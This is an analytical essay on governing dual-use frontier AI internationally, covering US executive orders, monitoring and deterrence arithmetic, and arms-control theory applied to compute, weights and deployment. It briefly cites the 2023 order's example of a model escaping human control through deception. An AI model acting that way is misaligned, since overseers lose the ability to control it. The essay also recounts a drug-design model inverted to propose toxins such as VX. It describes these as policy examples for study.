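# How the dual-use nature of frontier AI shapes the design of international governance

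## What dual use means and what an international regime can do

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications or, more broadly, both beneficial and harmful ones. Familiar examples are nuclear fuel, industrial chemicals and disease research. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is dual-use in both senses. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) explain in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that almost all modern AI systems are built with the same set of machine-learning techniques, so any sufficiently capable system will probably be dual-use.

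Governments have discussed governing AI together since at least 2023, when the G7 began its Hiroshima Process on AI and Britain hosted the first of a series of global summits. Such talks might produce a regime, meaning the rules, institutions and practices by which states jointly govern an activity. A regime forbids certain acts, called violations, and needs some way of making them rare. When a weapon has no other purpose, states can ban the weapon itself. Dual use rules out such a ban, because the states that fear a technology as a weapon also want it for its other uses.

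### Two senses of the term

The civilian-military sense of "dual use" comes from export control. US export regulations apply the term to items with both commercial and military uses, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of states coordinate export controls, covers items such as sensors, lasers and avionics. The concern is diversion, in which a state acquires something for a declared civilian purpose and hands it to its armed forces.

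Biologists widened the term "dual use" to include non-military harm in discussions of what they call "dual use research of concern". *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, a 2026 paper on machine learning in chemistry, applies the idea to that field, where the problem is that tools that are easy to use for good are also easy to use for harm.

The distinction between military and civilian uses of AI differs from the distinction between harmful and beneficial ones. Most people would call it beneficial for an army to use a model to find and repair security holes in its own networks, while a civilian fraudster could do harm by using the same model to impersonate a bank. Whoever drafts an agreement has to decide whether it will restrict military uses or harmful ones, and that decision largely determines who could violate it and how.

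| Possible violator | Crossing from civilian to military use | Crossing from beneficial to harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| A state | Trains a targeting model in a data centre it has declared as commercial | Searches for new poisons under cover of drug research |
| A firm | Sells restricted chips to a military buyer | Releases a model without checking whether it helps users make a poison |
| An individual | Smuggles chips for an army's supplier | Uses a public model to plan an attack or a fraud |

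States sign treaties, so an agreement binds them directly, but they are the hardest parties to punish. Firms are easier to punish. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that even countries well behind in technology can fine a multinational billions of dollars. However, they expect states to take more direct control of AI as its power becomes clear. Individuals fall under national law, but there are a great many of them because anyone with a phone can use AI, whereas specialists handle the inputs to a nuclear programme.

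### The "dual-use foundation model" in US law

The best-known attempt to write the idea into law is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and uses across a wide range of contexts (Federal Register, 2023). The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding software flaws automatically; and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added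 safeguards for users.

This definition uses "dual-use" in the beneficial–harmful sense. It does not mention military use, its weapons example is about amateurs, and its example of a model escaping control may involve no human wrongdoer. The definition is also broad. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms in a report under the order, though it noted that not every foundation model has dual-use capabilities.

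President Trump rescinded the order, including its definition, on January 20, 2025. A further order that month directed officials to review every policy and regulation based on it (Federal Register, 2025). Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, introduced a narrower, voluntary scheme. It asks companies to let the government examine "covered frontier models" for 30 days before they go to other trusted partners, and a classified test of cyber abilities determines which models are covered (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). As of mid-October, the administration had not published the resulting framework, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the models it covers among the details unknown to outsiders.

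### A drug search run backwards, and a secret about codes

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, used AI to look for new medicines. In 2021 its researchers were invited to speak at a conference on emerging technology and arms control. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* recounts that such invitations often lead speakers to think about how others could misuse their work. The company's team decided to test this on its own work.

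Their model proposed molecules and normally scored them, in simplified terms, as predicted benefit minus predicted toxicity. The researchers changed the minus to a plus. The search ran for under six hours, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer drug design. It yielded some 40,000 candidate toxins, including the nerve agent VX and many unfamiliar structures that the model predicted to be more toxic than VX. The team had worked from publicly available data.

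Nobody made or tested any of these molecules, so the experiment is weak evidence that AI puts nerve agents within an amateur's reach. *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* quotes the security scholar Margaret Kosal on the steps between a predicted structure and a weapon. Someone still has to synthesise the compound, which takes advanced chemistry, and then handle it safely until use. Both are harder when the chemical is new and its properties unknown. The experiment is much better evidence that inspection can miss a switch from designing drugs to designing toxic molecules. The company, its computers, its data and nearly all of its code were the same before and after the switch, so an inspector who examined any of them would have seen an ordinary drug company.

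On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography used on the internet while testing unreleased models. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), an Associated Press report, credits the models themselves with the discoveries. Cryptography scrambles information so that only the holder of a key can read it, and online banking, private messages and hospital records all depend on it. The companies informed the US government first, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, do not share the weaknesses. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.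 *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that US, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies had urged others to speed up the same change earlier in the week of the announcement.

Such knowledge is dual-use in both senses. It tells defenders which algorithms to replace and attackers which ones to break, and the attackers could be thieves or intelligence services. ABC News also reports that, according to the National Security Agency, adversaries of the United States already collect encrypted information to decrypt later. The finders also seem to have based how much they disclosed on the stakes. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two other attacks that affected no system in use, one on a proposed digital-signature scheme called HAWK and one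 on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

This kind of secrecy gives time for repairs but probably does little else, since two companies arrived at such findings independently within a few months, and Anthropic and OpenAI both note that American laboratories are not the only ones. Attackers also don't face a laboratory step that would slow them down, as they would with a nerve agent. While the methods stay hidden, outsiders cannot judge how much computing and engineering an attack would take.

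### Where a rule could take hold

AI has three main inputs: algorithms, data and compute (the computing power used to train or run a model). Emery-Xu and colleagues regard algorithms and data as poor targets for regulation because people can easily copy, share or steal them, and because rules on software may conflict with free-speech law in the United States and elsewhere. Compute is physical, so hardware is the natural place for regulation to start.

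The AI supply chain begins with specialised chips for data centres, which a small number of firms produce. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine circuits. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes those machines, and the United States has used export restrictions on them to limit China's access to advanced AI. An international rule could be less drastic, for example by requiring a record of who has held each chip between the factory and the data centre.

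A data centre holds thousands of chips in one place, so it is hard to hide. Executive Order 14110 required anyone who acquired a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, but these facts do not reveal what the owners use it to compute.

Training is the long computation that turns data into a model. The 2023 order required companies to report current and planned training runs above a set amount of compute, and to describe how they protected them. In 2024, Emery-Xu and colleagues put the computing cost of many frontier applications at around $100 million, which kept the number of developers small. Using a finished model cost as little as a few cents each time.

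Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others guard them against theft. Once weights have been published or stolen, no rule can recover the copies. The order called for companies to report who held the weights and how they secured them.

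Deployment is the stage when people use the model. A developer that keeps the weights private can restrict customers to an online interface, which lets it refuse requests, keep records or cut off a user. Governments can also intervene at this stage. The Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

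Acting early in this chain means there are fewer actors to watch, and a failure still leaves later chances to stop the harm. But purpose is hardest to judge at the early stages. The same chips could end up being used for a hospital or a missile programme, and their owner may not have decided which. The requests people type into a finished model are far better evidence of intent, but there are vast numbers of them and most are private.

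### Monitoring, incentives and standards

Monitoring means finding out what the parties do, through their own declarations, inspectors, devices attached to equipment or intelligence. Verification usually means that the parties gather and judge such evidence to decide whether everyone is keeping an agreement. The reporting duties in the 2023 order were monitoring by declaration within one country.

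Incentives change what a party gains or loses by its conduct. A regime might offer members chips, shared technology or access to advanced models, and punish violations with fines, export bans or exclusion from a market.

Standards are shared rules on safe conduct. For AI, they might specify how to test a model for dangerous abilities, how to secure its weights or when to hold back a discovery. Scientists sometimes write them without waiting for governments. In 1975, after a temporary halt to experiments that recombined DNA, a group of biologists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on precautions under which the work could resume. Their main sanction was professional disapproval, which does little to restrain someone who works outside the profession or doesn't care about its opinion.

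The tools are often combined. The United States bars airlines that fall short of its safety standards from flying into the country, which combines a standard with a penalty and requires someone to check the airlines. Whether a standard needs a penalty depends on what the parties could gain by ignoring it. If each mainly wants to follow the same rule as the others, agreeing on the rule may be enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by breaking the rule whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all kept it. They expect competition over military and economic power to push AI towards the dilemma, where norms tend to break down and the parties need explicit rewards and sanctions. Some proposals go further and call for caps on development or a single international body in charge of the most advanced systems.

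How far any of this can work for AI depends on whether an observer can tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, how much harm a violation would do, and whether anyone would notice it in time to respond. Telling uses apart gets harder as armed forces and civilian industry come to share the same systems, because an inspection then exposes more that a state wants to keep secret. The toxin search would have been hard to tell from legitimate work, since it differed by little more than a reversed mathematical sign, and hard to notice in time, since it took only an afternoon. It did no harm because the researchers went no further than producing a list. A training run that occupies a large data centre for months would be far easier to notice, though its purpose might be no easier to determine.

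## How harm and the chance of detection decide which tool fits

A state deciding whether to break an agreement can weigh what it would gain against what it would lose if the other parties found out. A small model of that choice shows how far monitoring, incentives and sanctions can replace one another. The numbers in it are invented and could measure money, security or anything else a government wants.

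### When compliance pays

Suppose that a violation brings a gain of g if nobody notices it. If the other parties do notice, the violator loses the gain, forfeits a reward R that the regime gives to members in good standing, and suffers a sanction S. The probability that they notice is p. A state that complies receives R for certain. A state that violates receives g + R with probability 1 − p and loses S with probability p. Complying is at least as good as violating when

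R ≥ (1 − p)(g + R) − pS

which simplifies to

p ≥ g / (g + R + S).

With a gain of 10, no reward and a sanction of 30, p must be at least 0.25, so the others must catch at least 25% of violations. If the gain rises to 100 and nothing else changes, they must catch 77%. Adding a reward of 70 for compliance lowers that to 50%. Incentives can therefore replace some monitoring, which is useful where closer monitoring would expose secrets.

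The reward has to be something the regime can still take away. Chips already delivered and techniques already learned no longer deter a member from violating the rules. A sanction likewise deters only a member that expects it to be imposed. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), point out that where members have to punish one another, the arrangement lasts only if they have reasons of their own to do so. Members may lack such reasons when the punishment also hurts them, as when an exporter loses sales by imposing an export ban.

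Standards mainly reduce g, the violator's gain. Part of that gain is usually an avoided cost, such as the expense of testing a model or guarding its weights, and a cheap common test reduces that cost. If g falls from 10 to 6, the required p falls from 0.25 to 0.17. Clear standards also prevent unintended breaches. Raising p or S does little to prevent these, since the party never weighed either.

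### How much harm the others can bear

The formula leaves out the harm to other people. It gives the point at which a calculating violator gives up, but some parties will try anyway because they misjudge the odds or want the gain more than outsiders supposed. Let H be the harm if an attempt succeeds, and suppose that the others can stop any attempt they detect. The expected harm per attempt is then (1 − p) × H, where p is the chance of detection. If H is 1,000 and the others will tolerate an expected harm of 10 per attempt, p must be at least 0.99. This minimum is the same whatever deters the violator.

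For a violation with an H of 20, a p of 0.5 would be enough. So when the harm is small, the detection rate that deters a violator may well be high enough to protect everyone else. When the harm is large, protecting everyone else requires a much higher rate than deterrence does. Catching one violation in four may deter a state that faces the modest temptation above, but any attempt that went ahead would carry an expected harm of 750.

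Deterrence still helps by making attempts rarer. But where monitoring can't bring the chance of detection close to 0.99, a regime also has to make attempts harder by restricting the chips, materials or knowledge they require. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that people who see AI as more dangerous tend to favour intervening earlier, during development, and the arithmetic supports that preference.

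Domestic law offers a similar choice between making people pay for harm afterwards and setting safety rules beforehand. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School compared the two in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). The better choice depends on whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

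Ability to pay matters most when the possible harm is very large. Suppose a company's project has a 1% chance of causing damage of 1,000, an expected harm of 10. If the company has assets of only 50, the most it can pay is 50, and its expected payment is 0.5. It will therefore go ahead if the project earns it 1, and it will refuse to spend 2 on a precaution that removes the risk. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses parties in this position, and Shavell (2005) describes how they take up harmful activities too often and take too little care when they do. A small firm whose model helped someone start an epidemic would be an extreme case.

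Liability is even weaker between states. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) notes that international tribunals can generally settle a dispute only if the parties consent, so a state that causes harm has a good chance of never being sued.

Safety rules also have a weakness, because regulators often know less about an activity than the people who carry it out. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) found that neither liability nor regulation is enough alone and that using both is generally better. Shavell concluded in the working-paper version of *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that major health and environmental hazards call for direct regulation. The worst violations of an AI agreement would belong with those hazards, although regulators' lack of knowledge is a bigger handicap in a field that changes this fast.

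### Noticing in time

So far p has covered any detection, however late, but a late one may be useless. The time it takes to discover a violation plus the time it takes to respond must be shorter than the breakout time, which runs from the decision to violate until the violator has a capability that matters.

Suppose inspectors visit every six months, and the other parties need three months to agree on the evidence and cut off supplies. If breakout takes a year, those parties have three months to spare even when the violator starts the day after a visit. If better methods shorten breakout to eight months, the same inspection schedule may be too slow. The parties could inspect more often, agree on their response in advance, or lengthen breakout by limiting the equipment that each state holds. Nuclear inspectors set their timeliness goals by similar reasoning.

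The United States has used a looser form of this test in arms control. In 1977 Congress required "adequate verification" of arms agreements. According to Chayes and Chayes, Carter administration officials took this to mean that the United States could identify significant evasions in time to respond effectively. Verification could therefore be adequate even if it missed small breaches.

For AI, breakout time could shorten or lengthen. Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that rivals could often replicate an advance within months or less. They also thought that followers might need longer to catch up if AI systems began to produce insights that build on one another. Imperfect monitoring might then be good enough. But a longer catch-up time would not help against a violation by the leader itself, or by someone who downloads published weights and can misuse them the same day.

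### False alarms

Monitoring can also fail by raising too many false alarms. Suppose inspectors watch 10,000 lawful sites and one violator. Their test wrongly flags 1% of the lawful sites and has a 90% chance of flagging the violator. On average it produces 100 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. A state accused on this evidence could truthfully reply that nearly all the alarms are false.

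Punishing a state after every alarm would weaken deterrence, because a state that may be sanctioned even when it complies has less reason to comply. If the gain from a violation is 10 and the sanction is 30, a 20% chance of punishing a compliant state raises the chance of detection, p, needed to deter violations from 0.25 to 0.40.

Following up each alarm with a second, independent test that has the same error rates leaves, on average, about one false alarm and 0.81 true ones, so nearly half the remaining alarms are real. But it also raises the violator's chance of going undetected from 10% to 19%. The second test takes up some of the breakout time too, and it usually means inspecting compliant sites more closely.

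Watching fewer sites works about as well. With 100 lawful sites instead of 10,000, the first test alone would give about 1.1 false alarms for every true one. This is a good reason to aim rules at the few data centres large enough to train a frontier model, provided smaller ones can't do the same damage.

Someone also has to interpret signs of a possible breach. Koremenos and colleagues expect states to centralise the collection of information when they are unsure about one another's behaviour. A central body can help them judge whether an apparent breach was deliberate or had a reasonable excuse. It can also make clear to everyone else that a state which retaliates is responding to a violation rather than committing a new one.

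### Rules that hold by themselves

Some coordination problems need no monitoring. Two countries choosing a format for reports of AI accidents, for example, might each get 5 if they use the same format and nothing if they don't. A country that abandons the shared format loses 5, so g is negative. Koremenos and colleagues give technical standards as the typical case in which nobody has an incentive to cheat. The hard part is agreeing on a format in the first place, if each country would rather that everyone adopted its own.

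In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side has an incentive to defect. Suppose two countries can each hold back a dangerous system or race to build it. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point instead of the 3 they would have got by holding back.

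Repetition can make the agreement hold. A country that races alone gains an extra 2 once, but loses 2 in every later round if its rival responds by racing too. A patient government will therefore hold back, as long as each side can see what the other has done. According to Xinyuan Dai, this repeated game has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s, so researchers have seen the institutions' main role as providing information about who has complied. Repetition helps less if one successful violation would settle the contest, because there may be no later rounds in which to punish it.

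An AI rule can shift from one type of problem to the other. Laboratories that want customers to trust their test results have good reason to share a testing standard. Once a laboratory can beat its rivals to market by skipping the test, the standard needs a penalty. Professional disapproval may not be enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the self-governance biologists began at Asilomar did not prevent the birth of gene-edited babies. They also argue that states will accept tighter limits while it is unclear who would win a race. A state that becomes confident of winning will want looser limits, or limits that keep newcomers out. If they are right, agreement gets harder as it becomes clearer who is ahead.

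### Whether treaties need enforcement

Scholars disagree about how often real treaties resemble the prisoner's dilemma. Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally intend to keep their agreements. They admit that nobody can prove this, since nobody knows how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They find it plausible because states negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials follow rules by routine, and governments feel some obligation to obey the law. Sanctions, they argue, are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

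When states fail to comply with a treaty, Chayes and Chayes usually blame unclear wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that large changes take. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully met their duty to report how much they used. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't do so without technical help. Export controls have similar gaps even in rich countries. Iraq's secret nuclear programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose governments presumably had the will and the means to stop them.

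A treaty can survive even a deliberate breach. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build early-warning radars only at the edge of their territory, facing outwards. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Siberia, and said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The United States protested for years without seriously considering withdrawal, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes compare this tolerance to that of American police, who seem content to let motorists drive about ten miles an hour over the limit.

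The comparison holds because one radar did not amount to a missile defence. In the model's terms, H was small and breakout was far off. A regime can't be as lenient about a violation that could do catastrophic harm the first time.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that high compliance proves little, because states choose which treaties to sign. They imagine a school board member whose district's orchestras now rehearse far less. She hears them make about as few mistakes as orchestras in a rival district that has kept up its support for music, and concludes that the cuts did no harm. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues therefore measure the "depth" of a treaty, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Many arms agreements were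 shallow. The first strategic arms agreement between the superpowers mostly froze their land-based missile launchers at existing numbers, and the second left room for their nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent.

Their own model is about tariffs. Two states begin with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them, and if one cheats, the other suspends the deal for a set number of periods. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. For the punishment to work, the violator has to lose at least as much as it gained by cheating, however much the victim was harmed. For an AI agreement, this means the most valuable limits would also be the hardest to enforce.

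Downs and colleagues also dispute that most violations are innocent. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, the United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and an Italian and a Japanese cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. Better monitoring would have helped, since the United States missed most of Japan's violations. But domestic politics also held the country back from acting on violations its officials knew about or suspected. For Downs and colleagues, transparency matters because of the reaction it provokes.

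They quote the Chayeses as arguing that a high chance of discovery deters violations whatever the sanctions. The formula supports this only in part. With no reward for compliance and no sanction, p would have to be 1, because a violator who is caught loses only the gain. A lower p is enough if the attempt itself is expensive. A violator that must spend 40 for a chance at 100 stops when p reaches 0.6. The chance of discovery alone might therefore deter an illicit frontier training run, but not the drug company's search for toxins, which cost next to nothing.

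Both schools cite the rules against oil pollution at sea as evidence for their view. An international limit on oil discharges from tankers had little success from 1954 to 1978, when discharges ran at several times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep the seawater used for stability from mixing with oil. Owners complied almost perfectly, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. A port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. The new rule raised both the chance of detection (p) and the penalty (S) by replacing a limit on conduct far out at sea with a requirement that an official could check in harbour.

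The strongest evidence against Downs and colleagues' argument is a group of agreements from the end of the Cold War that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and made large cuts to strategic warheads and conventional forces in Europe, all without any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues leave the question open because the Soviet political system was changing so much that nobody can say what the Soviet Union would have done without the treaties. Their caution is fair, but it also means, as they acknowledge, that a change in what governments want can achieve more than any sanction.

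For AI, the better explanation probably depends on which duty a government breaks. If it fails to report accidents or test models properly, it may well lack staff or clear instructions, in which case it needs help. That excuse wouldn't apply to a government that secretly trains a military system beyond an agreed limit, which would also gain a lot from the violation.

### Fitting the institution to the problem

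Koremenos and colleagues set out how the problems an institution faces should shape who may join, how many issues it covers, how centralised it is, who controls it and how easily it can change. Where the incentive to cheat is strong, they expect fewer members, more central authority and a wider range of issues. Linking issues gives members something to lose if they cheat. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. This benefit is R in the model above. Linking issues also makes bargaining slower, and a failure on one issue can spread to the rest.

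When states don't know how the world will change, they want flexibility. Commodity agreements, for example, typically expire after five to seven years unless their members renegotiate them. That would be a long time for a rule about AI to stay in force.

Each of these conjectures considers one problem while holding the others constant. Koremenos and colleagues warn that a strong incentive to cheat combined with uncertainty about behaviour can be much worse than either alone. Military AI has both problems.

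A small membership makes enforcement easier but leaves outsiders free to race ahead. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp suggest that a central AI body would probably have to choose between strict rules and wide participation. They point to the Paris climate agreement, where negotiators weakened the obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Larger memberships also slow negotiations. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26% tariff cut, while 125 parties took 91 months to agree a 38% cut in the trade round that began in 1986. Cihon and colleagues mention separate, narrower treaties as one way to get powerful states to accept at least some limits.

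If the arithmetic is roughly right, we should be able to predict which governance tools will work from the severity of the harm, the chance of detecting a violation in time, and how easy it is to distinguish harmful uses from benign ones. The pairings of tools and situations below are a hypothesis, and they apply only where someone gains by cheating.

| Harm from one violation | Would others notice in time? | Can they tell uses apart? | Tools that should fit |
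|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Yes | Yes | Standards, with penalties or compensation afterwards |
| Small | Yes | No | Detailed standards, regular reports and a way to settle disputes |
| Small | No | Yes or no | Standards, technical help and rewards, with tolerance for some breaches |
| Large | Yes | Yes | A ban or limit on the harmful use, with inspections and sanctions |
| Large | Yes | No | Limits on visible equipment or inputs, with rewards for accepting inspection |
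| Large | No | Yes | A ban on the use, plus restrictions on inputs to lengthen breakout |
| Large | No | No | Tight control of inputs, caps on development or joint control of the technology |

The history of arms agreements would count against these matches if states had reliably complied with a ban in one of the last two rows for decades with neither inspections nor control over inputs. It would also do so if bans with good inspections and credible sanctions had failed as often as bans without them.

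## Telling civilian from military use without exposing secrets

A regime that catches too few violators can send more inspectors, but an inspector who searches a factory for forbidden weapons also sees everything else the factory makes, which the state may have good reasons to keep secret. Dual use, here in its civilian–military sense, makes this conflict between inspection and secrecy worse, because the inspector has to look more closely to tell a forbidden activity from a permitted one.

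### When access becomes a threat

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rival states seldom agree to arm less because the access inspectors would need would also help an enemy defeat them. Such an agreement could save both sides a great deal of money and leave the balance between them unchanged. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by opening enough of its territory to inspection.

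In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. If we leave out the discounting of future gains, the first state keeps the deal when

[q + p(1 − q)]V ≥ qG − k

In this formula, k is the cost of an attempt to arm, q is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and G is the value of the new arms. V is the most the watching state can offer for compliance before it would rather abandon the deal. As before, p is the chance of detection. The bracket gives the chance that a cheating state loses V, either because its new arms work and become obvious or because the other state notices a failed attempt. With q at 0.1, V at 100, k at 5 and G at 500, p must be at least 0.39. If G doubles to 1,000, p must be at least 0.94.

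So the watching state needs a minimum level of access, but there is also a maximum. As it sees more, it learns where its rival's defences are weak, and at some point it gains more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum. If inspections revealed nothing militarily useful, there would be no maximum, and in the model the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

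Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. International inspectors were looking for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq obstructed them mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the sites of his Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' requests threatened the regime's security. American officials took his resistance as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

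### Distinguishability and integration

Technologies differ in how much access inspectors need to tell civilian from military use, and in how much that access reveals. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) traces these differences to two properties it calls distinguishability and integration.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four attributes and integration by two.

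| Property | Attribute | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishability | Physical traits | Small, or identical to the civilian version | Large, or visibly different |
| Distinguishability | Development path | Same equipment and methods as civilian work | Separate design and production |
| Distinguishability | Deployment pattern | Similar places and routines | Different places and routines |
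| Distinguishability | Conversion speed | Fast | Slow |
| Integration | Range of use | A few isolated tasks | Many tasks in many places |
| Integration | Marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) | High | Low |

A battleship scores high on distinguishability because its guns and armour set it apart from a cargo ship and nobody can quickly turn one into the other. A germ with both medical and military uses scores low because it is microscopic. When some attributes suggest high distinguishability and others suggest low, Vaynman and Volpe weigh their relative importance.

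Military and civilian integration are rated separately because they can differ. Armies use artillery widely, but its main civilian use is triggering avalanches. Cost matters because cheap technologies spread. Small drones, for example, became cheap through commercial competition and then came into use across many military missions and industries.

High integration makes inspection dangerous because other weapons may use the same technology or be in the same building. Suppose states agreed to ban armed drones and sent inspectors to civilian drone factories. The inspectors could learn the design of a valuable power system, which would help a commercial rival. They could also learn which factories would supply an army in wartime, and an enemy could use that to choose targets.

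A hypothetical example shows how the properties combine. Suppose an agreement is worth 60 units to each state and needs a detection rate of 0.8. National intelligence alone achieves 0.6 if military use is easy to distinguish and 0.4 if it isn't. Inspections can make up the rest, but they expose secrets. Each extra 0.1 of detection does the inspected state 5 units of harm if the technology has few uses and 20 if it is everywhere. The total harm is then 10 for a distinguishable technology with few uses, 20 for an indistinguishable one with few uses, and 40 for a distinguishable one in wide use. All three are below 60, so the agreement is still worthwhile. For an indistinguishable technology in wide use, the harm is 80, so there is no deal.

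Vaynman and Volpe call that last combination the "dead zone" for arms control. When the only difficulty is telling uses apart, they expect states to accept intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities. When the only difficulty is that inspections could expose secrets, they expect states to rely on their own intelligence gathering or restrict what inspectors can see. They expect the prospects for arms control to be best when neither difficulty arises.

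### Twenty-four technologies in 29 episodes

There is no standard list of weapon technologies, so Vaynman and Volpe made one. They included every technology that states have used in the modern era to arm themselves with distinct weapons or platforms that carry weapons, and they checked the list against the text of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. The list has 24 technologies. Five of them (rockets, space systems, drones, firearms and biological agents) changed character over time and count as two episodes each, for a total of 29 episodes.

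| Zone | Episodes | Examples | Support for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few constraints | 2 | Rockets since 1970, early space systems | 2 strong |
| Detection problem | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology, early rockets | 4 strong, 2 neutral |
| Disclosure problem | 16 | Aircraft, warships, artillery, cruise missiles | 13 strong, 3 neutral |
| Dead zone | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, space systems since 1970, biological technology since 1953 | 4 strong, 1 moderate |

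The moderate case is biological technology since 1953, where states agreed on a ban but not on how to verify it. Two of the neutral cases are early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, which states had other reasons not to limit. The other three are airships, railcars and torpedoes, where victors imposed limits on defeated countries and the effect of the technology is hard to isolate.

Strong support in 23 episodes and contradiction in none is less decisive than it sounds, because Vaynman and Volpe drew up the categories, rated the technologies and judged the outcomes themselves. They published a codebook and case studies, so others can check the ratings, but many of these are matters of judgement. For example, they rate aircraft as highly distinguishable from 1903 onwards, yet in the interwar negotiations that Coe and Vaynman describe, the United States ruled out limits on military aircraft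 because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. Moving interwar aircraft into the dead zone would also fit the theory, since no agreement on them emerged, but a theory that fits either rating is easier to confirm than it looks.

The prediction for the detection zone is similarly loose. Vaynman and Volpe count the inspection regime for nuclear technology as strong support, but also the failed attempt to limit early rockets, because states sometimes find no acceptable way to monitor. They count motor vehicles as strong support for the dead zone simply because no agreements exist, yet treat the same outcome for hypersonic vehicles as neutral. The evidence for the dead zone therefore comes from a few technologies, and states may yet reach agreements about some of them.

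### Two technologies that changed zone

Rockets and space systems make a better test, because the same two superpowers negotiated over both as the technology changed.

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the Soviet military and space programmes used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the United States asked to inspect civilian launch sites as well as military ones. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

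By the early 1970s both countries had moved many of their long-range missiles into hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack. Space rockets grew larger, kept their liquid fuel and stayed on well-known launch pads above ground. In 1971 American analysts could easily tell the missiles from the space rockets. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in the strategic arms talks, SALT I and SALT II.

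Coe and Vaynman instead attribute this success to better satellites, which allowed each side to count the other's missiles without its permission. In a later paper, Vaynman and Volpe argue that the change in the rockets mattered independently of any improvement in satellites. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a silo's distinctive appearance helps only if the other side can see it. American satellites had found the launch sites by 1962, which favours the later account. SALT I also required little of either side, so the temptation to cheat may have been modest anyway.

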